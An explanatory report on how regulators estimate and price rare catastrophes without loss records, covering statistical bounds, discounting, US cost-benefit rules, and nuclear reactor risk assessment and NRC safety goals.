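# How Regulators Have Priced Low-Probability Catastrophes Without Actuarial Data, and What Carries Over to AI

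## How a regulator puts a number on a disaster that has no loss record

Governments permit some activities that could kill thousands of people or wreck a large part of an economy, and they have to prepare for natural events of the same size. Most such disasters lack actuarial data, a record of past losses long enough to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. Few nuclear reactors have melted down, no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, and advanced AI is only a few years old. Officials have still had to decide how much of the risk to allow and how much to spend on guarding against it, and either decision puts a value on the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

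### How an insurer prices a common loss

An insurer that covers 100,000 houses might know from its files that about 200 of them burn in a typical year and that a fire costs $150,000 on average. Each house then costs it an average of 0.2% of $150,000, or $300 a year, and the premium is that sum plus a margin for expenses, profit and bad years. The margin can be small if the fires are independent of one another, because the yearly count then has a standard deviation of about 14 and rarely exceeds 240.

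An insurer can price fire cover from past losses because it has seen many fires and because fires strike separately. Catastrophes usually meet neither condition. The insurer has seen one or none, and when one comes it hits many policyholders at once, so selling more policies adds to the danger instead of averaging it out. With a new technology, the loss record may also be a poor guide because this year's systems differ from the ones that ran last year without a disaster.

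### What fifty quiet years prove

Even a record with no disasters gives some information about how likely they are. Suppose the disaster has the same probability p every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

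For 50 years without a disaster, the upper bound is 3/50, or 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation). Such a record therefore cannot rule out a disaster that happens about every 17 years on average. If the yearly risk were 1.4%, the chance of 50 years without a disaster would be about 50%.

Getting the bound on a plant's accident risk below 1 in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 years without an accident. Regulators can lower it faster by pooling the records of similar plants. If 100 plants run for 50 years without an accident, they supply 5,000 plant-years, which lowers the bound for each plant to 0.06% a year. But the bound on an accident somewhere among the country's 100 plants is still about 6% a year.

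Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for this situation, gives an estimate rather than an upper bound. After s events in n trials, it puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 50 years without an event, that is 1/52, or 1.9%. The formula assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start, so with no years of observation it gives 50%. When the record is short, this assumption largely determines the result. A regulator who wants a better estimate needs information from outside the loss record.

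### Adding up losses, deaths and distant years

Once there are probabilities from somewhere, the standard way to combine them is the expected annual loss: the yearly probability of each possible loss times its size, summed over all losses. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a $1 billion storm, a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 billion flood and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 trillion collapse. The terms are $100 million, $200 million and $200 million, and the expected annual loss is $500 million. From fifty years of records the country could estimate the storms fairly well and the collapse hardly at all. If the true chance of the collapse is 1 in 1,000, the total is $2.3 billion. (The problem is worse where the distribution has a fat tail, with extreme outcomes that become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.)

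Many disasters do most of their harm by killing people, so a regulator needs a way to express deaths in money. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average, so the value is $10 million. Economists infer what people will pay from surveys and from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. The figure concerns small changes in risk spread over many people, so it is awkward to apply to a catastrophe. Most people who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk would not pay $1 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk, if only because they do not have $1 million.

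The estimate also depends on when the loss would occur. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which an analyst scales a future loss down to a present value, so a loss L that falls t years from now has a present value of L/(1 + r)ᵗ. One justification for discounting is that money not spent today can earn a return. At 7% a year, $1.2 billion grows to $1 trillion in a century. Over long periods, the choice of rate greatly affects the present value.

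| Discount rate | Present value of a $1 trillion loss 100 years away | Present value of an expected loss of $10 billion every year, for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $138 billion | $500 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $333 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion | $143 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% divides the present value of the distant loss by about 120, which has the same effect as dividing the disaster's probability by 120. It divides the present value of the recurring risk by only 3.5, because much of that risk falls in the next few decades. Disputes about discounting are therefore central for slow harms such as climate change, but matter much less for an accident that could happen next year.

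### A limit, a price or a budget

"Pricing" a catastrophe can mean setting a limit on risk, a price per unit of harm, or a budget for prevention. A limit might cap each plant's yearly chance of a given accident at 1 in 100,000. A price might be a set number of dollars for each expected death or each tonne of emissions. A budget caps what a government will spend on prevention each year. If the cost of safety is known, setting any one of these also determines the other two.

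An accident at a hypothetical plant would kill 10,000 people. The operator can add three safety measures, A, B and C. Each costs $9 million a year and cuts the remaining risk by 90%.

| Measures in place | Total cost a year | Yearly chance of the accident | Cost per death avoided by the last measure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | n/a |
| A | $9 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |
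| A and B | $18 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| A, B and C | $27 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million |

A regulator who sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes the operator install A and B. This costs $18 million a year and implies that avoiding a death is worth at least $10 million but less than $100 million. A regulator who instead values each death avoided at $20 million will choose A and B and reject C, which results in the same risk and cost. A legislature that grants $18 million gets the same result if the money goes to the cheapest measures first.

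The limit, the price and the budget give the same result only if the cost and risk estimates are right. If the measures cost ten times as much as estimated, the limit still requires the operator to install A and B, now for $180 million a year. Under the price, the regulator stops at A, and the $18 million budget is too small for any of the measures. If the accident is instead ten times as likely as estimated, the limit and the price both lead to C, while the fixed budget leaves the risk at 1 in 10,000. Errors of this size are easy to make without a loss record, so the type of rule matters as well as the number in it.

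### The American rules for weighing costs and benefits

In the United States, the general duty to compare costs with benefits comes largely from presidential orders. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order told agencies not to regulate, to the extent the law allowed, unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, still governs federal rulemaking. McCabe (2026), in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, quotes that order's instruction to assess all costs and benefits, including those "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An agency may therefore count the benefit of preventing a disaster that has no loss record, even if it cannot express that benefit in dollars.

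The method is in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules. OMB issued the first version on 17 September 2003, and it took effect for proposed rules at the start of 2004 and for final rules a year later (Graham 2004, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*). The circular covers "economically significant" rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. In this version, OMB advised agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and the higher rate reflects the return on private investment.

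OMB replaced the text of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. It set a default discount rate of 2.0%, up from 1.7% in the April draft, and dropped the 7% rate. Xie notes that OMB also kept its advice on distributional weighting, which gives a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person. For distant effects, OMB supplied rates that decline over time, from 2.0% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172, according to the National Law Review. Under that schedule, a $1 trillion loss a century away would have a present value somewhat more than the $138 billion in the table above.

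The peer reviewers OMB consulted had reservations about this. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) supports a revision, with caveats. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist 2024) collects complaints about relying on one rate. Joseph Aldy thought a lower main rate reasonable but was concerned about using a single rate where several would convey the uncertainty, and Cary Coglianese warned of "a false sense of precision". The case against a single rate is strong for a catastrophe a century away, because raising the rate from 2% to 3% cuts the present value by more than half.

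The revision did not last. On 31 January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) and directs OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the one from 2003. OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February, about six weeks after the revision had begun to apply to final rules. The list of memoranda that OMB publishes, with entries up to late June 2026, includes no later one on Circular A-4, so the 2003 text with its 3% and 7% appears to be in force. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection, that the revocation conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. (OMB also publishes discount rates every year under a different document, Circular A-94, but OMB (2026) states that the latest set does not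 apply to regulatory analysis.)

Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and OMB sets each agency an annual allowance for the added cost of its rules. For fiscal year 2025, the total added cost had to be significantly below zero. Because the allowance counts only costs, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and averts an expected loss of $5 billion passes a cost-benefit test but still uses $1 billion of allowance, which the agency must offset elsewhere. Regulations on military, national security and homeland security functions are exempt, and the OMB director can exempt others.

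Agencies have also differed on what to do when they distrust a number. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles. Its reason, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), was that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. It would still count the emissions avoided. McCabe, a former EPA official, objects that this removes one side of the cost-benefit comparison. Researchers have decades of health data on air pollution, so if uncertainty justifies dropping the dollar value there, it also justifies dropping it for every disaster that has never happened.

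The Department of Transportation can skip a cost-benefit analysis if it makes a reasoned finding that the expected impact or the safety need makes one unwarranted, under an April 2026 rule described in National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Congress can also forbid an agency to compare costs and benefits. Mondaq notes that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to write its regulations without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars. Presidential orders apply in addition to such statutes and cannot change them. An agency may therefore be bound by a limit that Congress set without stating a price, although the limit still implies one.

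### Four questions for each precedent

Regulators have dealt with the missing record in very different ways for reactors, pandemics, climate change and terrorism. Four questions make their answers comparable:

- What replaced the loss record? An analysis of component failures, for instance, misses any failure that nobody thought to list, while a count of past outbreaks misses a pathogen unlike the old ones.
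- How did the estimate become a limit or a sum of money? This is where the value of a statistical life and the discount rate come in, and they can move the result more than the probability does.
- Did it change a decision? Some estimates arrived after the decision, or sat beside it.
- How did it fare against events?

By the 3/n rule, a decade without a disaster is very weak evidence for a low risk estimate, but a single disaster can be strong evidence against it. If an agency puts a yearly risk at 1 in a million and the disaster happens within 50 years, the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than right, because a correct estimate would mean the disaster had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in that time.

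## Reactor accidents: estimating frequency from component failures

By 1975, large water-cooled power reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, according to the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American reactor regulator. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. By the 3/n rule, this record shows only that the risk was below 1.5% per reactor-year, which would still allow up to three melts every two years in a fleet of 100 reactors.

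Pumps, valves and switches fail often enough that engineers can count the failures and estimate their probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the frequency of an accident, even one that has never happened, by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. This works only if engineers have listed the ways the accident could happen and know how much one failure raises the probability of another.

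### From a failed pump to a death toll

An assessment starts with initiating events, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of power from the grid. These are dangerous because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and without cooling it eventually melts. For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with the fuel either safe or damaged.

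To get the probability at a branch, analysts draw a fault tree. They begin with the failure of the system and work backwards to the equipment faults and human errors that could cause it. If any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when all are small. If several faults must occur together, they multiply the probabilities, as long as the faults are independent.

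Suppose normal cooling at a hypothetical plant is interrupted once a decade on average. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the fuel, which melts only if both fail. Out of every 1,000 times a pump is needed, it fails to start 4 times, has a stuck valve 3 times, is out for maintenance twice and has been wrongly switched off once, so it fails 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the fuel will melt an average of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 times a year, or once every 100,000 years.

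In a real assessment, analysts repeat this for thousands of sequences and add up the frequencies of those that damage the fuel. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) calls this a Level 1 assessment, the kind the NRC uses most in its decisions. At Level 2, analysts estimate how the containment building might fail and how much radioactive material would escape. At Level 3, they combine the release with weather and population data to estimate deaths, illness and economic damage.

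### Two pumps with one weakness

The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is probably much too low, because the two pumps may share a manufacturer, a power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. This can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. Suppose each pump still fails on 1% of demands, but 10% of those failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The chance that both fail on demand is then 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate causes, or about 0.00108. At 0.1 demands a year, a melt would occur about once in 9,000 years, which is about eleven times as often as the first estimate.

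| Emergency pumps | Share of failures with a common cause | Yearly chance of a melt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | None | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Two | 10% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Three | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1% | 1 in 50,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, adding a third makes the plant 100 times safer. But if 10% of failures disable every pump, the third pump cuts the risk by only 7%. If using different designs reduced these shared failures to 1%, two pumps of different designs would be safer than three of the same design. The percentage of failures that are shared matters most, but it also has the least data behind it because shared failures are rare.

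Levels 2 and 3 continue the same arithmetic, and each step adds another uncertain number. If the containment fails in one melt out of ten, a large release happens about once in 90,000 years. If the wind then blows towards a town one time in five and the release kills 500 people there, the plant causes about 0.001 expected deaths a year.

### Estimates before 1975

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power before the NRC existed, began by estimating only the consequences of an accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the study WASH-740 for Congress, which was about to limit the industry's liability. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the study's worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Brookhaven's analysts did not calculate the probability of such an accident. The AEC polled experts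 and cited a figure of around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude".

Reactors had grown, and an update in the mid-1960s raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. According to Wellock, the AEC put this toll in context by commissioning the Planning Research Corporation to estimate the likelihood of a major accident. The company had limited operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two a year. A separate estimate combined judgement with component data and put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

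Until 1966, officials relied on containment buildings to hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the fuel. Experts then recognised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might breach its containment, so officials had to consider how likely such an accident was. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the industry now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to matter.

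A dispute about emergency shutdown showed how wrong that argument could be. General Electric estimated the odds of a routine disturbance in which the reactor failed to shut down at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the estimate "nonsense". AEC staff estimated the chance that a shutdown system would fail when needed at about 1 in 1,000, partly because one fault could disable all its redundant parts. At a reactor in West Germany, a defect shared by the shutdown relays had already disabled them.

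### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of reactor accidents together. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. His team analysed two plants that were about to start operating, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and joined event trees to fault trees as described above. To estimate the consequences, they calculated 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The NRC published the result as WASH-1400 in October 1975.

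The team estimated that a reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year across the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. The AEC's leaders had expected a much lower figure. According to Wellock, Rasmussen gave a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a melt with serious health effects at a meeting in May 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees. Another surprise was that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

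The team calculated that a core melt would seldom kill anyone, because most of the radioactive material would stay in the building or in the ground beneath it. They put the chance of an accident with 10 or more deaths at 1 in 3 million per reactor-year, and of one with 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. For 100 reactors, the second figure becomes 1 in a million per year. The NRC summary noted that this was also the estimated chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city. Charts at the front compared reactor accidents with fires, dam failures and air crashes, and showed non-nuclear accidents as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

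The charts counted only deaths soon after an accident, on the ground that no comparable figures existed for later deaths from non-nuclear accidents. This left out most of the harm. For an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year, the team's figures imply fewer than 10 early deaths but also about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. The charts also compared reactor accidents, whose figures were all calculated, with air crashes and fires, whose figures were mostly counted from actual events. Notes under the charts gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. The total excluded sabotage because the team found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

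### The review of 1978 and the accident of 1979

In response to heavy criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a group of seven outside reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and the study team's inability to quantify common-cause failures.

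Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous. Rasmussen's team had given little credit to operators' ability to improvise, which operators did in 1975 when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama affected several safety systems at once. Other errors made reactors look too safe. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. If he was right, a regulator has little more to rely on than the 3/n rule.

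The nuclear industry's side largely agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had worked on the original fault trees, calculated that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It also argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high.

The reviewers criticized the executive summary especially sharply because they thought it described the report poorly and was open to misuse. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told its staff not to use the study's results uncritically.

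On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Small leaks made worse by human error were among the accidents that Rasmussen's team had ranked high more than three years earlier. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect that ranking.

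After the accident, both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic methods. The NRC used these methods to write rules about shutdown failures and total loss of power, according to its *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). In 1988 it also asked operators to look for weak points in every plant. The agency set its safety goals, which the next section covers, in the same period.

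### Five plants and panels of experts

The NRC's next large assessment was *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150. It reexamined the Surry and Peach Bottom plants and added Grand Gulf, Sequoyah and Zion, but it included earthquakes and other external hazards for only two of the five. The NRC issued a draft in February 1987 and substantially revised both the analyses and the text after public comment and peer review.

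Some important questions had no data, such as whether a containment building would survive the surge of pressure when molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel. For these, the NRC used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Panel members received training in probability and studied the same evidence, then each gave a range of values with reasons. Analysts averaged the answers with equal weights, drew many sets of values from the combined ranges, and ran each set through the model. This produced a spread of results instead of a single number.

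How expert estimates are averaged matters a great deal when they differ by factors of ten. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 27,000, because the most pessimistic estimate accounts for nearly all of it. Without that estimate, the mean would be about 1 in 180,000. A regulator who sees only one of these figures cannot tell how much it depends on which experts were consulted.

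The NRC Office of the Inspector General summarises the resulting estimates as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 core melts per plant per year. In the report itself, the NRC advised caution about any figure below 1 in 100,000, partly because the analysis might have missed some events. In a 1984 review of the method, the NRC had put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten for failures inside the plant, and 10 to 30 in either direction for external hazards. It also noted that nobody could check the results directly, because reactors had not run for long enough.

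### What 20,000 reactor-years show

The record is now much longer, with roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation at the world's power reactors. Large parts of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, after a tsunami knocked out their backup power. That makes three accidents and five melted cores. Estimating the core damage frequency of an average reactor requires counting cores, while a government that wants to know how often to expect a nuclear disaster should count accidents.

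The answer also depends on which reactors are counted. Chernobyl could arguably be left out, because its design was very different from the light-water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water) that the American studies covered. One could also argue for adding smaller partial melts in early power reactors, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

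| Reactors included | Rounded reactor-years | Frequency with Fukushima as one | Frequency with Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| All light-water reactors | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All power reactors, large melts only | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All power reactors, with the three partial melts above | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2,500 |

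These frequencies are all 2.5 to 8 times Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, but with so few accidents, chance could explain part of the gap. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of accidents at the world's light-water reactors so far would be 0.8, and the probability of two or more would be about 19%. The record therefore does not refute his estimate if Fukushima counts as one accident. If it counts as three independent meltdowns, the total is four, and the probability of four or more is about 1%.

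The three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, so the second comparison is not a fair statistical test. It does show that assessing each reactor separately misses causes that disable several at once. The flood disabled all three reactors, just as a shared defect would disable both pumps in the example.

Lower estimates fit the accident record less well. At 1 in 100,000, the low end of the range from 1990, the chance of two or more light-water accidents would be about 1%. If Rasmussen's core-melt figure had been 12 times too high, as Science Applications' average suggests, the chance would be about 0.2%. Analysts made both estimates for American plants, not for a Japanese plant on a tsunami coast, so this is stronger evidence against applying them to the world fleet than against applying them to American plants.

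An early test had given the opposite result. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study of that name with the records of commercial and American naval reactors and concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. The article appeared before cameras inside the Three Mile Island vessel showed how badly the core had melted, and before Chernobyl and Fukushima.

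Reactors today may well be safer than the historical average, since operators changed equipment and procedures after each accident, but there have not yet been enough reactor-years to confirm it. More than 6,000 reactor-years have passed since Fukushima without another core melt, which by the 3/n rule puts the risk below about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. That upper bound is higher than every historical frequency in the table.

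### Learning from near misses

Regulators can learn faster from precursor events, which are smaller failures that form part of a sequence leading to a catastrophe. Since 1979 the NRC has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme for American reactors. When equipment fails or an unusual disturbance occurs, analysts enter it in a model of the plant as having happened and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least 1 in 1,000.

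Suppose that normal cooling stops in the invented plant, and one pump fails but the other works. Once the first pump had failed, the chance of a melt was 1% if the pumps fail independently, and about 11% if 10% of failures have a common cause. In a fleet of 100 such plants with that 10% share, at least one pump would fail when needed about once every five years, but both would fail only about once in 90 years. The regulator could start to correct its estimate of the common-cause share long before several melts had occurred, by tracking how often the second pump fails along with the first.

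Analysts can also add up these probabilities to estimate how often core melts occur. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 precursors, each with a 1 in 200 chance of having led to a melt, the expected number of melts is 0.1, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. This estimate still depends on the plant models, and it can be wrong if they leave out an important path to a melt.

An event can reveal a danger that analysts had discounted. Rasmussen's team had considered failure of the reactor vessel too unlikely to affect the overall risk. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity in the vessel's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The fuel was undamaged, but the NRC classed the event as a significant accident precursor.

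### Omitted scenarios, human error and dependence

Nobody can prove that an event tree is complete. Rasmussen's team acknowledged this but thought they were unlikely to have missed anything that would change the total much. By 1990 the NRC could list failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps and hidden dependencies between systems. The NRC added that the same experience had revealed new ways to rescue a plant in trouble. That is a fair reply, but the new remedies do not necessarily offset the new dangers.

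Fukushima partly supports the method, because Japan had relied mostly on fixed design rules. In *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) argue that reluctance to make probabilistic assessment mandatory left the country exposed to rare external hazards. They add that the plant's tsunami defences could have been improved in 2008, but the work was postponed. Japanese utilities now make such assessments and report core damage frequencies of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year. Some figures for particular hazards, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, are as low as 1 in 10 billion a year. Ten billion years is more than twice the age of the Earth, so no geological record could support such a number. Zheng and colleagues also warn that operators may lean towards optimistic models, and that Japan's regulator generally comments on the assessments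 without rigorous independent checks.

It is hard to model both how people cause accidents and how they stop them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry's safety record, objects that risk studies assume fewer worker mistakes than plants actually have. It says the studies also assume full compliance with safety rules, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year, and no design faults, although hundreds are found each year. The main reply is Lewis's point about Browns Ferry, that people also stop accidents in ways that no fault tree includes. In 1994, NRC staff still listed human error, safety culture and faults in design or construction as technical difficulties.

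Rasmussen's team defended their treatment of dependence between failures by pointing out that their estimates for whole safety systems closely matched experience wherever measurements existed. This check is useful, but it works only for systems that fail often enough to measure. The joint failures behind most catastrophes are much rarer, so estimates of their frequency still depend on judgement about how much the safeguards have in common.

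The NRC's broader answer to all three objections is that the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, which the method exposes but does not create. A regulator who does not calculate has the same gaps but cannot see them. This argument seems right for comparing two sequences or deciding which pump to replace, because many of the errors affect both sides of the comparison. It is much less reassuring when the regulator wants to know whether the total frequency is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

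Lewis and colleagues therefore advised the NRC that it should generally not rely on absolute probabilities unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. Since 1995, the NRC's policy has been to use the method alongside its older approach, defence in depth. Defence in depth requires layers of protection, from careful construction to a containment building and an evacuation plan. A plant must have every layer, even if the calculations suggest that the earlier ones will hold.

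## Reactor accidents: setting a risk limit and a dollar value

Even if regulators could perfectly estimate how often a reactor core will melt, they would still have to decide how often is acceptable. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress did not define the phrase. For decades American regulators licensed reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting, according to the NRC's 2025 staff history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

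After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both urged the agency to explain what it considered safe enough. In response, the NRC adopted safety goals in 1986 for how small the risk to people near a plant should be. It also uses a dollar value for radiation dose to help decide whether an operator should pay to reduce the risk further.

### Numbers proposed before 1986

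In 1973 AEC staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning any that exceeded the radiation doses in the siting rules, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews the agency's work, proposed the same frequency for a much worse accident, one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

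The committee drafted the first full set of trial goals in 1980, using coal power for comparison. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same output from a reactor, it set a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths and an upper limit of 10. To give large accidents extra weight, it raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power 1.2. One accident with 1,000 early deaths therefore counts about four times as much as 1,000 accidents with one early death each.

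The Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry trade group, proposed keeping the yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person near a plant. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute would have accepted an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, about the risk people accept in everyday life, but he wanted designers to aim far lower. He also argued that owners, to protect their investment, would often demand more safety than the public did.

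### Two goals and two health objectives

The Commission that heads the NRC issued its final policy statement in August 1986 and has not changed it since. The statement sets two qualitative goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

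To judge whether plants meet these goals, the Commission uses two numerical health objectives, each set at 0.1% of a risk people already face.

| Harm from the plant | People whose average risk counts | Background risk a year | Objective a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death after a reactor accident | Those within 1 mile | About 1 in 2,000, from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer | Those within 10 miles | About 1 in 500, from all other causes of cancer | 2 in a million |

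The policy statement gives only the percentages. The yearly objectives come from an industry method for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020. Dividing those objectives by 0.001 gives the background risks. The Commission chose 0.1% because, at that level, people living or working near a plant would have no special reason for concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the percentage is a cautious choice rather than a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

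Tying the objectives to background risk means, oddly, that if fatal accidents became 50% more common across the country, a reactor could impose 50% more risk on its neighbours and still meet the prompt-death objective.

Both objectives also concern the risk to the average person, so they do not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant that exactly meets the cancer objective causes 0.002 expected deaths a year if 1,000 people live within 10 miles, and one a year if 500,000 do. The advisory committee noticed this in 1985 and called the cancer objective an individual goal, not a societal one. The second qualitative goal, which is about society, therefore has no number that really tests it.

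### Working targets for core damage and large releases

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires a full Level 3 assessment, which models weather, population and evacuation. The NRC therefore uses two simpler targets in most of its work. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. A large early release is a significant, unmitigated escape of radioactive material before people close to the plant have evacuated.

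The second target follows from the prompt-death objective. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the yearly risk to the average person within a mile does not exceed 5 in 10 million as long as the release has at most a 5% chance of killing that person. NRC staff used existing risk assessments to choose a frequency that would meet the objective without being much stricter than necessary.

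A similar calculation connects core damage to cancer. At one accident in 10,000 years, a plant meets the objective of 2 in a million if the accident gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. With the NRC's current estimate of cancer risk, that corresponds to an average dose of about 34 rem. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for the biological damage it does, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources.)

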